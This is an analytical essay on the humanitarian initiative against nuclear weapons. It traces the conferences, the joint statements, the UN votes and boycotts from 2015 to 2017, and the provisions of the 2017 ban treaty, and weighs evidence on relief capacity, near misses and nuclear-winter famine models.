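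This modestly supports the theory that the ban was an act of resistance. Two governments with nuclear weapons came to a meeting that states without them had organised, and felt obliged to answer those states. Alistair Burt, a former British minister, told Parliament that he slightly regretted keeping Britain away from Nayarit, according to Article 36's *Parliamentary debate on NPT discusses UK's participation in the humanitarian initiative*. But neither government changed its policy, and China, France and Russia still sent no official delegation. Kmentt (2021), in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW*, complains that the nuclear-weapon states never did more than acknowledge in general terms that the consequences exist. He organised the Vienna conference for Austria and is hardly neutral, but the British speech fits his description.

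### From shared harm to a right to take part

Taken together, the three summaries contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The effects of a nuclear explosion would cross borders, so they concern states that are not at war.
2. No state or agency could care adequately for the victims, so prevention is the only protection.
3. While the weapons exist, the chance that someone will use them, by decision or by accident, is above zero.
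4. Every state therefore lives with a danger that it did not choose and could not cope with, and is entitled to a part in deciding about it.
5. Because the harm would be catastrophic, the acceptable level of use is none, and even a low probability of use is too high.

The case for giving states without nuclear weapons a say is stronger than the case for eliminating the weapons. A government in Africa or Latin America can reasonably ask about launch procedures without knowing the exact risk of a launch, just as people who live below a dam can ask for the inspection reports without proving that it will burst. This gives the government a right to ask but not yet a right to decide. Eide made a modest version of the claim in his foreword to *Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens* (Borrie and Caughley, 2013), writing that it was "equally legitimate for nuclear and non-nuclear states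 alike to care". Kmentt goes further and argues that a threat to all humankind should not be the security prerogative of a few.

The argument for abolition leaves out what would happen without the weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping them carries a one in a thousand chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a billion people. That averages a million deaths a year. Suppose also that abolishing them would raise the annual chance of a conventional war between great powers, with 50 million dead, from 0.5 per cent to 3 per cent. That adds an average of 1.25 million deaths a year, so keeping the weapons would lead to slightly fewer deaths. If the nuclear risk were twice as high, keeping them would lead to far more. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the size of the catastrophe is not enough to decide whether abolition would save lives.

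Supporters of the initiative can reply that averages hide how much of the harm from a failure of deterrence would fall on countries that never consented to the risk. Kmentt suspects that the nuclear-weapon states avoided the subject because they would have had to admit that they accept such effects on bystanders for the sake of their own security. If defenders of deterrence answer that bystanders benefit from the peace too, they are making a claim about other countries' interests, and those countries might expect to be consulted.

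### Could anyone help the victims?

Hiroshima provides the main direct evidence on relief. According to figures the Red Cross uses, the bomb killed or injured 270 of the city's 300 doctors and 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses. Kellenberger added that the death toll in Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew two- to threefold over the next five years. The Hiroshima bomb had a force of about 15 kilotons, equal to 15,000 tonnes of conventional explosive, and many modern warheads are several times more powerful. Article 36's *UK to snub discussions on humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons* (2013) cites a study by British campaigners, which estimated that a 100-kiloton warhead detonated over Manchester would kill 81,000 people and injure 212,000 within one minute. England's hospitals had roughly 135,000 beds in total at the time, most of them already occupied.

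Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, raised the Oslo finding in the House of Lords in November 2013 and asked what evidence the government had if it disagreed. In Hansard's *Nuclear War* (2013), the minister, Lord Wallace, did not dispute the finding and called the Norwegian work "a very useful expert contribution". His reply looks like a concession, but the government treated its plans for responding to a nuclear explosion as confidential, so it may have had capacities it did not want to discuss.

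The three chairs stated the finding with different degrees of confidence. The Oslo chair called adequate relief "unlikely" and said that building the capacity "might not be possible". The Nayarit chair called it "a fact" that nobody had the capacity and said that building it "would not be possible". In Vienna the Austrians limited the claim to explosions in populated areas, wrote that such capacity was "unlikely ever to exist", and allowed that preparation could still reduce the harm, for instance after a terrorist attack with a crude device. None of the summaries cites a study to explain these changes. The Vienna version is the easiest to defend. The evidence supports it strongly for an attack on several cities, but less so for one small explosion in a rich country, where shelter, evacuation and outside help could save many lives.

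### Near misses

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study published between the Nayarit and Vienna meetings, examined thirteen incidents from 1962 to 2002 in which someone came close to using nuclear weapons. In November 1979, screens at the American air defence command showed a massive Soviet attack, but the data came from an exercise. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crew.

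These cases show that the chance of a mistake is above zero. Like the eighty years without nuclear war, they are much less informative about how large it is, because none of them ended in a launch. If each of the thirteen incidents had a one in a thousand chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance that at least one would do so was about 1.3 per cent. If each had a one in twenty chance, the total was about 49 per cent. The files do not show which is closer, and governments may have kept other incidents secret. Austria's statement that the risks "increase over time" is hard to support from this record, unless Austria meant only that a constant yearly risk adds up.

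### Soot, cooling and famine

The claim about borders depends heavily on climate science. Fallout from one explosion can drift into neighbouring countries, but it would do little to people on another continent. Smoke from burning cities might harm them. In theory, some of the soot rises above the clouds into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it higher, so it can spread around the world and stay up for years.

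Campaigners at the time of the conferences relied on work that began with *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007). It modelled a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, assuming that the war would put five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the model, the average temperature at the Earth's surface fell by about 1.25°C and stayed low for years. *Nuclear Famine* (Helfand, 2013) combined such results with crop models and warned that two billion people would be at risk. This figure, which was not a forecast of deaths, covered people who were already badly fed and much of the population of China, where the models showed harvests falling sharply.

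*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) later estimated in more detail how soot would affect each country's food supply. With five million tonnes of soot, about 255 million people would have no food by the end of the second year. With 47 million tonnes, from the largest India–Pakistan war considered, about 2.5 billion people would have none, and after a war between the United States and Russia, more than five billion. These numbers assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only a little. The largest South Asian case also involves 500 warheads of 100 kilotons each, more than the two countries are thought to have. Even so, the smallest case would be one of the worst famines in history, with most of the deaths outside the war zone.

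Critics mostly dispute the first link in the chain, the soot. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires and found that far less soot would reach the stratosphere, too little for lasting global cooling. Robock and his co-authors replied that Los Alamos had chosen a suburban area with too little to burn and had stopped the fire simulation too early. Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, varied the amount of fuel. With little fuel, most of the smoke stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain removed it. With as much fuel as a dense city might contain, they found cooling similar to Robock's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much fuel there is in Karachi or Mumbai and how fiercely it would burn. Researchers could survey the fuel, but the fires are harder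 to test because they can't be reproduced at the scale of a city.

Brian Toon, who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, is open about these difficulties. CISAC's announcement of his lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), puts deaths from explosions in populated areas in the hundreds of millions and suggests that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many. It describes deaths from blast and burns as fairly easy to compute, but environmental deaths as difficult to predict.

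The argument for standing does not depend on the high estimates, or even on soot cooling the planet. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026) argues that even a limited exchange could set off failures in food, water, energy and finance far from any explosion, because those systems are tightly connected. A country that imports most of its grain could suffer badly even without any cooling. The Vienna text's claim that the effects "could even threaten the survival of humankind" does depend on extreme climate outcomes, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

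### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly decided on 24 December 2024 to have the question studied again. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, an independent scientific panel is to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scales, from the first days to decades later. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the proposal in committee. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* takes such opposition as proof that the governments know how devastating their weapons are and want to keep the public from finding out. But the governments may have had less sinister reasons, such as expecting the panel to serve as a platform for the ban treaty.

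In July 2025, the UN Secretary-General appointed a panel of 21 experts to examine the effects of nuclear war (Onmanorama, *UN panel to examine effects of nuclear war*, 2025). They work in seven groups, reviewing existing research and doing their own. The panel consulted governments and outside experts in New York on 30 April 2026, during the NPT review conference, and held a session in Geneva on 14 September. It has not published any findings yet, and its report is due in 2027.

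The panel could narrow the dispute over soot if it includes the critics of the famine models and gets both sides to run the same cases. It will persuade nuclear-armed governments only if they believe that it might have reached a different conclusion. Masao Tomonaga, a deputy chair of the panel and a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told reporters at the launch that the panel hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). His statement does not help the panel's credibility, because whether a nuclear war would do that is one of the things the panel is supposed to find out.

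### The joint statements and the Humanitarian Pledge

While the conferences went on, a growing group of governments read out joint statements on the humanitarian consequences at UN and NPT meetings.

| Date | Meeting | States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | NPT preparatory committee | 16 |
| October 2012 | UN General Assembly, First Committee | 35 |
| April 2013 | NPT preparatory committee | 77, later 80 |
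| October 2013 | UN General Assembly, First Committee | 125 |
| October 2014 | UN General Assembly, First Committee | 155 |
| April 2015 | NPT review conference | 159 |

The early numbers are easy to check because the statements list their supporters. Pressenza's text of the first has 16 names, including the Holy See. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the humanitarian dimension of nuclear disarmament* (2012) lists 34 UN members and the Holy See, which is why some accounts give 34 and others 35. For the April 2013 statement, Fihn's *With or without them* (2013) gives 77 supporters the day after the South African ambassador read it out, while Borrie and Caughley give 80, a figure from the South African mission a month later. A few governments probably added their names in between. Corbyn's British parliamentary motion, *Humanitarian Consequences Of Nuclear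 Weapons* (2013), gives the figure of 125, and slides by the Austrian organiser, Kmentt's *The Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Consequences of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), give 155. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Record 159 countries agree on inhumanity of nuclear weapons* (2015) reports the final figure of 159.

Support grew quickly, from 16 states to 159 in three years, or more than four-fifths of the parties to the NPT. If joining the statement counts as adopting a norm, then in the spring of 2013 the initiative passed Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of one third of all states. But signing showed only that a government was willing to endorse the wording, and it had no consequences for defence policy. Belarus, now an umbrella state, supported the statements in 2012 and 2013. Japan had supported them since October 2013 and went on relying on American nuclear weapons.

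The Humanitarian Pledge involved a greater commitment, and fewer governments accepted it. Austria issued it in its own name at the end of the Vienna conference, promising to work with others to "stigmatise, prohibit, and eliminate" nuclear weapons, as the European Leadership Network reported. On 18 May 2015, at the NPT review conference, Austria announced that it was changing the name from the Austrian Pledge to the Humanitarian Pledge because so many other states had endorsed it. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Austrian document on nuclear abolition supported by 86 nations* (2015) reports that 86 states had done so by then and that Japan was not among them. Three weeks after 159 states had agreed that the consequences of using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic, little more than half that number had endorsed a promise to seek a prohibition.

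Umbrella states account for part of the difference. On 30 April, 26 countries, including Australia and Japan, had issued a separate statement that also stressed the inhumanity of nuclear weapons but asked for phased disarmament that took account of security. Tanaka (2015), in *26 nations, including Japan, issue joint statement at NPT conference*, saw it as partly an attempt to restrain the states that wanted a ban. Japan supported both this statement and the one with 159 names. Like the British ambassador in Vienna, its government accepted the evidence about harm but rejected the conclusion that others drew from it.

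The Pledge called for "effective measures", a phrase from Article VI of the NPT, to fill a "legal gap" in the rules on prohibiting and eliminating nuclear weapons. It did not specify a treaty, and the governments that endorsed it still had to agree on one in the UN votes that followed.

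## Votes and boycotts from 2015 to 2017

The NPT review conference of 2015 ended in May without a final document because the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected the draft. Borrie and colleagues describe the dispute as ostensibly about the Middle East, but the draft's passages on disarmament were lost too. Governments that wanted a ban took their case to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and won a series of votes over the next two years. The vote counts and absences are firmer evidence of governments' positions than the joint statements of 2012 to 2015, because a vote to open negotiations has consequences.

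### The working group in Geneva

On 7 December 2015 the Assembly voted 138 to 12, with 34 abstentions, to set up a working group on the legal measures that a world without nuclear weapons would need. *Taking Forward Multilateral Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* (2016), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, gives enough detail to identify the twelve opponents as six possessors (the five nuclear-weapon states and Israel) and six umbrella states in central and eastern Europe. India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour.

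The five nuclear-weapon states said that the resolution ignored security and that only a consensus-based process could include everyone. They did not oppose every working group. Iran had proposed a rival one but withdrew the draft for lack of support, and an American spokesman told the Arms Control Association that Washington would not have opposed it.

The group met for fifteen days between February and August 2016. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, though most of their allies did. Thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean states proposed negotiating a prohibition, and ten states from several regions wanted a conference to begin in 2017. A rival group, made up mostly of umbrella states, preferred a "progressive approach", starting with measures such as bringing the nuclear test ban into force. UNIDIR points out that both camps accepted that a prohibition would eventually be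 necessary, but disagreed about whether it should come before, during or after the elimination of the weapons. The timing mattered because an umbrella state that accepts a prohibition only after elimination never has to choose between the prohibition and its ally's protection.

By August the ban's supporters had a majority but were still willing to bargain. After days of closed talks, they let the draft report describe "widespread support" for a 2017 conference instead of "majority support", according to *OEWG Report, Vol. 2, No. 19* (Acheson, 2016), a campaigner's account of the last day. On 19 August Australia, speaking for fourteen umbrella states including itself, said even this was unacceptable and called a vote. An Australian spokesman called this "the most effective way to register our opposition", according to the Arms Control Association's *Group Seeks Nuclear Ban Negotiations*.

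With consensus gone, the majority had no reason to keep the weaker wording. Guatemala's proposal that the group recommend a conference in 2017 passed by 62 votes to 27, with 8 abstentions. The group then adopted the amended report by 68 to 22, with 13 abstentions. The Lowy Institute's *Australia writes itself out of nuclear disarmament diplomacy* (2016), a scathing commentary published four days later, says that Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway had been ready to accept the compromise.

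Acheson counts at least 107 states in favour of negotiations, far more than the 62 that voted for Guatemala's amendment. The larger figure seems to rest on statements by regional groups, such as the African states. Many members of these groups cannot have been present, since only 103 states took part in the final vote.

### The mandate to negotiate

The General Assembly's First Committee, in which all UN members deal with disarmament, took up the proposal on 27 October 2016. In three related votes that afternoon, support fell and opposition grew as the texts came closer to requiring action. The United Nations' *First Committee Sends 22 Texts to General Assembly* reports that a resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons passed by 143 votes to 16, one on the Humanitarian Pledge by 135 to 33, and the resolution to begin negotiations the following year by 123 to 38, with 16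 abstentions.

Some governments avoided the last vote. Hall (2016), in *NATO Shores Up Hegemonial Power Through Nuke Deterrence*, found that at least seven states voted on the other resolutions but missed this one, and saw the Afghan delegate leave the room just before it. Hall works for ICAN's German branch, but the official totals are consistent with this, since 182 states voted on the Pledge and 177 on the negotiations. Afghanistan voted yes in December, so its delegate probably left to avoid trouble with a powerful friend.

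The full Assembly adopted the proposal as resolution 71/258 on 23 December, by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The resolution called a conference in New York to negotiate a legally binding prohibition, encouraged every member state to attend, and applied the Assembly's rules of procedure unless the conference agreed on others (UN General Assembly 2017). Yes votes had fallen by ten since October, mainly because 32 states did not vote, up from 16. The timing, two days before Christmas, may explain the absences.

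The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Taking forward multilateral nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2016) lists Albania, Estonia and Italy, all members of NATO, as voting yes. All three had opposed the same proposal in October, and Estonia and Italy had been among Australia's fourteen in Geneva. The number of no votes fell by exactly three between October and December. Mistakes in voting or recording are more likely than three changes of policy that left no other trace.

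### The vote on the treaty

The conference met from 27 to 31 March and from 15 June to 7 July 2017. No nuclear-armed state took part, according to the Inquirer's *122 countries adopt global treaty banning nuclear weapons*. Of NATO's 29 members at the time, only the Netherlands attended, Chatham House (2021) reports.

On the last day, the Dutch representative objected to the text and asked for a recorded vote. The conference adopted the text by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining.

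| Vote (yes–no–abstained) | Possessors | Umbrella states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group set up, December 2015 (138–12–34) | 1 yes, 6 no, 2 abstained | 6 no, others abstained | None against |
| Working group report, August 2016 (68–22–13) | All absent | 14 publicly rejected the draft | Most of the yes votes |
| First Committee, October 2016 (123–38–16) | 1 yes, 5 no, 3 abstained | 27 no, 1 abstained | 122 yes, 6 no, 12 abstained |
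| Resolution 71/258, December 2016 (113–35–13) | 5 no, 3 abstained, 1 did not vote | 3 yes, 24 no, 1 abstained | 110 yes, 6 no, 9 abstained, 31 did not vote |
| Adoption of the treaty, July 2017 (122–1–1) | All absent | 1 no, others absent | 122 yes, 1 abstained |

The two rows for late 2016 count 28 umbrella states: the 25 countries then in NATO that had no nuclear weapons of their own, plus Australia, Japan and South Korea. They exclude Belarus, which now counts as an umbrella state and abstained in December. The 2017 total is not strictly comparable with the others, because the conference gave full rights to Palestine and the Holy See, which are not UN members.

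Almost all of the opposition came from states that relied on nuclear weapons for protection, whether their own or a protector's. Among the other states, 110 voted yes in December and only six voted no: Andorra, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Micronesia, Monaco, Montenegro and Serbia. Montenegro was about to join NATO and Micronesia depends on the United States for its defence, so both still had reasons to side with a nuclear-armed power. This pattern fits the sceptics' view that governments put security first, at least for states that believed they had something to lose.

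Some states voted for the treaty without committing to join it. The United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty* summarises the speeches that followed the vote. The Marshall Islands warned against reading its statement as a decision to sign, and mentioned its alliance with the United States. Sweden supported adoption but listed objections to several articles. Switzerland regretted that the negotiations had not been more inclusive.

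### The odd cases

North Korea voted for the working group in 2015 and for negotiations in October 2016, then did not vote in December and stayed away from the conference. It had tested two nuclear devices in 2016, so its yes votes can hardly have been a first step towards disarming. The votes set it apart from the United States without committing it to anything, because a resolution calling a conference does not oblige any state to attend.

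China, India and Pakistan abstained in both votes on the mandate. (The UN's summary of the October meeting describes China's representative as explaining a vote against, but Reif (2016), in *UN Approves Start of Nuclear Ban Talks*, and Hall both report an abstention.) China said it favoured a complete ban but that this would take time. It also repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which would have made voting no awkward. India has long sponsored a resolution asking the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva to negotiate a convention against using nuclear weapons, and that year's version passed on the same afternoon, by 128 votes to 50. India could therefore support a prohibition negotiated in the Conference, where it had a veto, without supporting one negotiated where it had none. Hall takes the three abstentions as a sign that these governments could at least imagine a world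 without nuclear weapons. That may be so, but all three skipped the negotiations, as did the states that voted no.

Norway had hosted the Oslo conference in 2013, so its opposition looks like a reversal, but a conservative government took office later that year. At the working group, Norway sided with the progressive camp but, according to the Lowy Institute, was willing to accept the compromise report. It then voted no in October and December. Norway had been ready to examine the harm nuclear weapons cause, and even to let others call for a ban, but it would not back negotiations that might lead to a conflict with NATO's nuclear policy.

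The Dutch government faced opposing pressure from its parliament and its NATO allies. Chatham House names a parliamentary motion of 28 April 2016 as an important reason for its decision to take part in the negotiations. The Netherlands abstained in the October and December votes, when almost every other ally voted no, and then joined the talks in New York with three conditions: a treaty had to be compatible with NATO membership, allow adequate verification and leave the NPT undamaged. Its representative said that the final text met none of them. The Dutch had also proposed a "temporality clause" to address the conflict with NATO, but many other delegations disliked it.

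Singapore had voted for the mandate and said it remained committed to a world free of nuclear weapons. It objected to the treaty's relationship to other agreements. Other delegations had not accepted its proposals, including one about the treaty that makes South-East Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Singapore also mentioned the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an understandable concern for one of the world's busiest ports, where American warships regularly call. It thought the conference should have taken more time.

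### One objection or sixty-two

The Dutch objection on 7 July shows how much the choice of forum mattered. At an NPT review conference, where the parties decide by consensus in practice, that single objection would have blocked the treaty. In New York the president replied that adoption needed two-thirds of the states present and voting, and the conference adopted the treaty a moment later.

Under General Assembly rules, "present and voting" covers only states that vote yes or no, so abstentions and absences do not count. With 122 votes in favour, opponents would have needed 62 against to stop the treaty. If all 38 states that had voted no in October had attended and voted no again, they and the Netherlands would have cast 39 votes against, and the treaty would still have passed with 76 per cent. To defeat it, they would also have had to persuade about fifteen of the 122 supporters to vote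 no instead.

A reluctant state does best to attend talks run by consensus, because it can block whatever it dislikes. When talks are decided by majority vote, attending gives it one vote and a chance to persuade others. A nuclear-armed state used to a veto may see little value in this, and the five nuclear-weapon states insisted on consensus partly to keep their veto. Acheson describes the supporters' principle as a process "open to all, blockable by none".

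The United States defended consensus as pragmatic and credited it with the progress made so far on disarmament. This argument has some merit, because a majority can adopt a strict treaty but cannot impose it on states that do not join. The choice was therefore between weak commitments that included the possessors and strong ones without them. But by 2016 the consensus forums had not produced even weak commitments for years, so the non-possessors had little to lose by leaving those forums.

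### How the boycott worked

On 17 October 2016, ten days before the First Committee voted, the American mission to NATO asked allies and partners to vote no and "not to merely abstain", and to stay away from any negotiations. It made the request in a paper called "Defense Impacts of Potential United Nations General Assembly Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty", which ICAN (2016) published.

The paper argued that at least nine of the possible treaty elements listed in the working group's report would directly affect America's ability to defend its allies. According to Hall, it said the United States could no longer send nuclear-capable bombers over allied countries to reassure them, or refuse to say whether its ships carried nuclear weapons. It also said an ally that signed might feel obliged to block all nuclear cooperation within NATO, whether or not it had taken part in that cooperation before.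 A reader's comment under Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) quotes a further warning that a treaty could affect states outside it, even before it entered into force.

*NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016), a reply by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, objected that the list collected every suggestion made in Geneva and was not a draft treaty. It also denied that a ban would stop members from taking part in military alliances or joint operations. The first point is correct, but the fears in the paper it answered were not far-fetched. The final treaty prohibited hosting an ally's nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands gave its NATO commitments as a reason for voting no.

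It is harder to say how many votes the paper changed. Every NATO member except the Netherlands voted no in October, including Canada, Germany and Norway, which had been ready to accept the compromise in August. American pressure may have moved them, but they might have opposed the October resolution anyway, because it would start negotiations, while the August compromise only described what other states supported. France, Russia and the United Kingdom also lobbied. Hall heard that diplomats had warned some states that their relationships with nuclear-armed powers might come "under strain", and South Africa's representative spoke in July 2017 of "incredible" pressure not to take part.

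The protest became public on 27 March 2017, when the talks opened. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the General Assembly hall with her British and French colleagues and diplomats from other allied countries to explain why they were boycotting the talks. She asked whether anyone believed that North Korea would agree to a ban. It was a fair question. North Korea had voted for the talks five months earlier, but that did not show it would agree to a ban.

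On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in a joint statement that they had not taken part in negotiating the treaty and did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to" it, as TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty* reports. London CND's *UK refuses to ‘sign, ratify or ever become party to’ nuclear* quotes their conclusion that their legal obligations would not change. But a treaty can make a state's allies less willing to cooperate even if it doesn't change that state's legal obligations, as the United States had feared in its paper.

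### Reasons and replies

The boycotters mainly argued that a ban would not remove the dangers that make states want nuclear weapons. Robert Wood, an American ambassador, told the First Committee that political and security conditions were holding up disarmament, not a lack of legal instruments. He said the United States was ready for further reductions with Russia, but that some states were unwilling. Austria replied that if nuclear weapons were indispensable for security, more states would conclude that they needed them too. Austria's reply exposes an inconsistency in telling other countries to do without these weapons, but it does not show that a state facing a nuclear-armed enemy could safely disarm. Perkovich faults both sides for avoiding that question.

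The boycotters also said that a ban without the nuclear-armed states would achieve nothing. Austria answered that no comparable treaty had started with universal membership, and that this one would prepare the ground for a later system of elimination and verification. This is a reasonable account of how a treaty might grow, but it gives no reason to expect that the nuclear-armed states will ever join.

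France argued that a ban would undermine the NPT and deepen the divisions among its members, and Russia's representative predicted chaos. Brazil replied that states joining the ban would be repeating their promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, which could only strengthen the NPT. UNIDIR thinks the complaint about division confuses cause and effect. The timing supports UNIDIR's view, at least for the years up to 2016, because the Conference on Disarmament was deadlocked long before anyone voted on a ban.

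Australia made a weaker argument at the working group, that negotiations would burden small countries. Palau's delegate replied that this burden would be nothing compared to living with the effects of more than 300 nuclear tests in the Pacific. According to the Lowy Institute, Australia never mentioned its real reason, that a ban would make it harder to keep relying on American nuclear weapons.

### Whether staying away paid

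The boycott helped the majority by removing the governments most likely to insist on exceptions. No participant had nuclear weapons, and only the Netherlands belonged to a nuclear alliance, so the conference could write prohibitions that ruled out nuclear deterrence. The absent states still had some influence. Ecuador's representative would have liked the treaty to forbid financing nuclear weapons and moving them through a country's territory, and Argentina and Iran also regretted that it did not address transit. The Philippines' representative said that the text balanced such proposals against the need to encourage nuclear-weapon states to join. The drawbacks for the majority were that no government with nuclear weapons had helped to write the treaty, and that its provisions on verification were thinner than Sweden and Switzerland wanted.

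By staying away, the nuclear-armed states could say that others had written the treaty without them and that it had nothing to do with them. The boycott was not legally necessary, since a state can negotiate, vote no and remain unbound, as the Netherlands did. Its benefits were political. Attending would have implied that states without nuclear weapons were entitled to put deterrence on the agenda, which is the standing they wanted, according to the resistance theory. It would also have brought allied governments into a process that their parliaments might have pressed them to finish by signing, and the American paper shows how much Washington worried about such splits.

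The Lowy Institute argues that Australia should have joined the process early and steered it. The best evidence for this is from Geneva, where the ban's supporters had a clear majority but gave up the word "majority" to keep the umbrella states on board, and took back the concession only after Australia forced a vote. In New York, Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands all wanted stronger verification, and might have got it with thirty more delegations on their side. The Dutch experience suggests otherwise, because the Netherlands attended, argued its case and proposed a clause to reconcile the treaty with NATO, but still could not accept the final text.

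Both cases involve different kinds of concession. Supporters would compromise on wording, and probably on procedure and verification, but they would not accept a treaty that left room for deterrence, because their purpose was to reject it. The nuclear-armed states cared mainly about deterrence, so attending would probably have gained them little beyond a better-drafted treaty that they still refused to sign. The umbrella states had more to gain, because they could have pressed for provisions that made it easier to join the treaty while staying in an alliance. If they had failed, they could have voted no, as the Netherlands did while remaining in NATO.

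## The treaty text: what it forbids and whom it binds

The ban treaty's twenty articles set strict prohibitions for members but leave most of the work of dismantling an arsenal, and verifying that it is gone, for later. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints the articles along with the parties' later decisions.

### What members give up

Under Article 1, a member may never develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. It may not transfer them to anyone, receive them, use them or threaten to use them. It may not help, encourage or induce anyone to do any of these things, or seek such help for itself. It also may not let another state station nuclear weapons on its territory.

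These rules apply "under any circumstances", which settles for members a question that the International Court of Justice left open in 1996. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict but, in a passage Perkovich quotes, could not decide whether use would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. Members of the treaty have given up that possible exception. Costa Rica loses nothing by this, but for Israel or Pakistan, protection against a threat to the state's survival is the main reason to have nuclear weapons.

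Deterrence depends on a threat, so the ban on threats rules it out. But the treaty does not define a threat. An ultimatum clearly counts, while a government might argue that a published doctrine about when it would launch threatens nobody in particular. This ambiguity matters little for states that have nuclear weapons, because the treaty forbids them to have the weapons anyway.

The ban on assisting and encouraging matters more to umbrella states. Escorting an ally's nuclear bombers would surely be assistance. It is less clear whether a government "encourages" possession when it signs an alliance statement praising nuclear deterrence. No court has automatic authority to decide, because Article 11 leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose. Article 16 forbids reservations, so an umbrella state cannot join the treaty and exempt its alliance duties from it.

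In 2020, 56 former leaders and ministers from 22 umbrella states, including two former secretaries-general of NATO, published an open letter urging their countries to join the treaty. They argued that neither the treaty nor their defence pacts would stop a member from staying in an alliance with a nuclear-armed state. They accepted that a member could never help or encourage an ally to use, threaten to use or possess nuclear weapons. On their reading, a member could share in NATO's conventional defence but not in its nuclear planning. All the signatories had left the offices they listed, so the letter is weak evidence of what a serving government would accept.

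### Two ways for a possessor to join

A state with nuclear weapons could join the treaty before or after disarming. If it disarmed first, Article 4 would require it to cooperate with a "competent international authority", which would verify that its whole weapons programme had permanently ended and report to the other members. This requirement applies only to states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty. South Africa, which dismantled its bombs long before then, only had to declare that it had once had them.

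A state that joined while it still had nuclear weapons would have to take them off operational status immediately. Within 60 days it would have to submit a legally binding plan, with a timetable, for eliminating the weapons and the facilities that made them. It would negotiate the plan with the authority, and the next meeting of members would have to approve it. The state would pay for the destruction and the verification.

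Article 4 would therefore give non-possessors the standing they lacked under the NPT. If France joined while it still had nuclear weapons, Ireland and Kiribati would help decide whether its plan for dismantling them was good enough. But they would have this role only if France chose to join.

At their first meeting, in Vienna in June 2022, the treaty's members set two deadlines that the text had left to them. A state that has nuclear weapons when it joins has at most ten years to destroy them, and a later meeting can grant up to five more if unexpected difficulties arise. A state that hosts another country's weapons has at most 90 days to get them removed.

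| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Declare any nuclear weapons it has or used to have, and any foreign ones on its territory | Every new member | 30 days |
| Take weapons off operational status | Possessor | Immediately |
| Submit a plan for elimination | Possessor | 60 days |
| Have another state's weapons removed | Host | At most 90 days |
| Begin talks on a comprehensive inspection agreement | Non-possessor without one | 180 days, with the agreement in force within 18 months |
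| Destroy all its weapons | Possessor | At most 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 |

The United States and Russia each have roughly 5,000 warheads, so either would have to dismantle about 500 a year to meet the ten-year limit set by the treaty's members. No nuclear-armed state took part in setting the limit, and none has accepted it as realistic.

### Prohibit first, verify later

The treaty does not name the authority that would negotiate and verify disarmament, or say how it would work. Brazil and Mexico's *Designation of a Competent International Authority/Authorities* (2022), a working paper for the Vienna meeting, counts Article 4 among the provisions that make the text a disarmament treaty. But in the action plan from that meeting, members concluded that they did not have to designate an authority yet, or even by the time a possessor of nuclear weapons joined. If a possessor joined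 before then, the UN Secretary-General would call an extraordinary meeting. In March 2025 the members extended the mandate of a working group on the authority's "future designation".

The chairs of that working group defend the gap in a United Nations transcript, saying it leaves room to design verification for a specific disarming state. This is sensible, because verifying the end of North Korea's small, secretive programme would be very different from verifying the end of America's. States that had never built a warhead were also badly placed to write rules for inspecting one, but they could finish a prohibition without help from the nuclear-armed states.

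Perkovich, writing about the May 2017 draft, thinks the omission could make disarmament harder. Inspectors have never verified the dismantling of warheads, except in the unusual case of South Africa, and nobody knows exactly how much bomb material the nuclear-armed states have made. A disarmament system would have to cover that material, missiles, weapons laboratories and the people trained in them. It might also need far more intrusive inspections of civilian nuclear industry everywhere. Perkovich asks whether the hundred or so states that support a ban would accept such inspections and share the cost.

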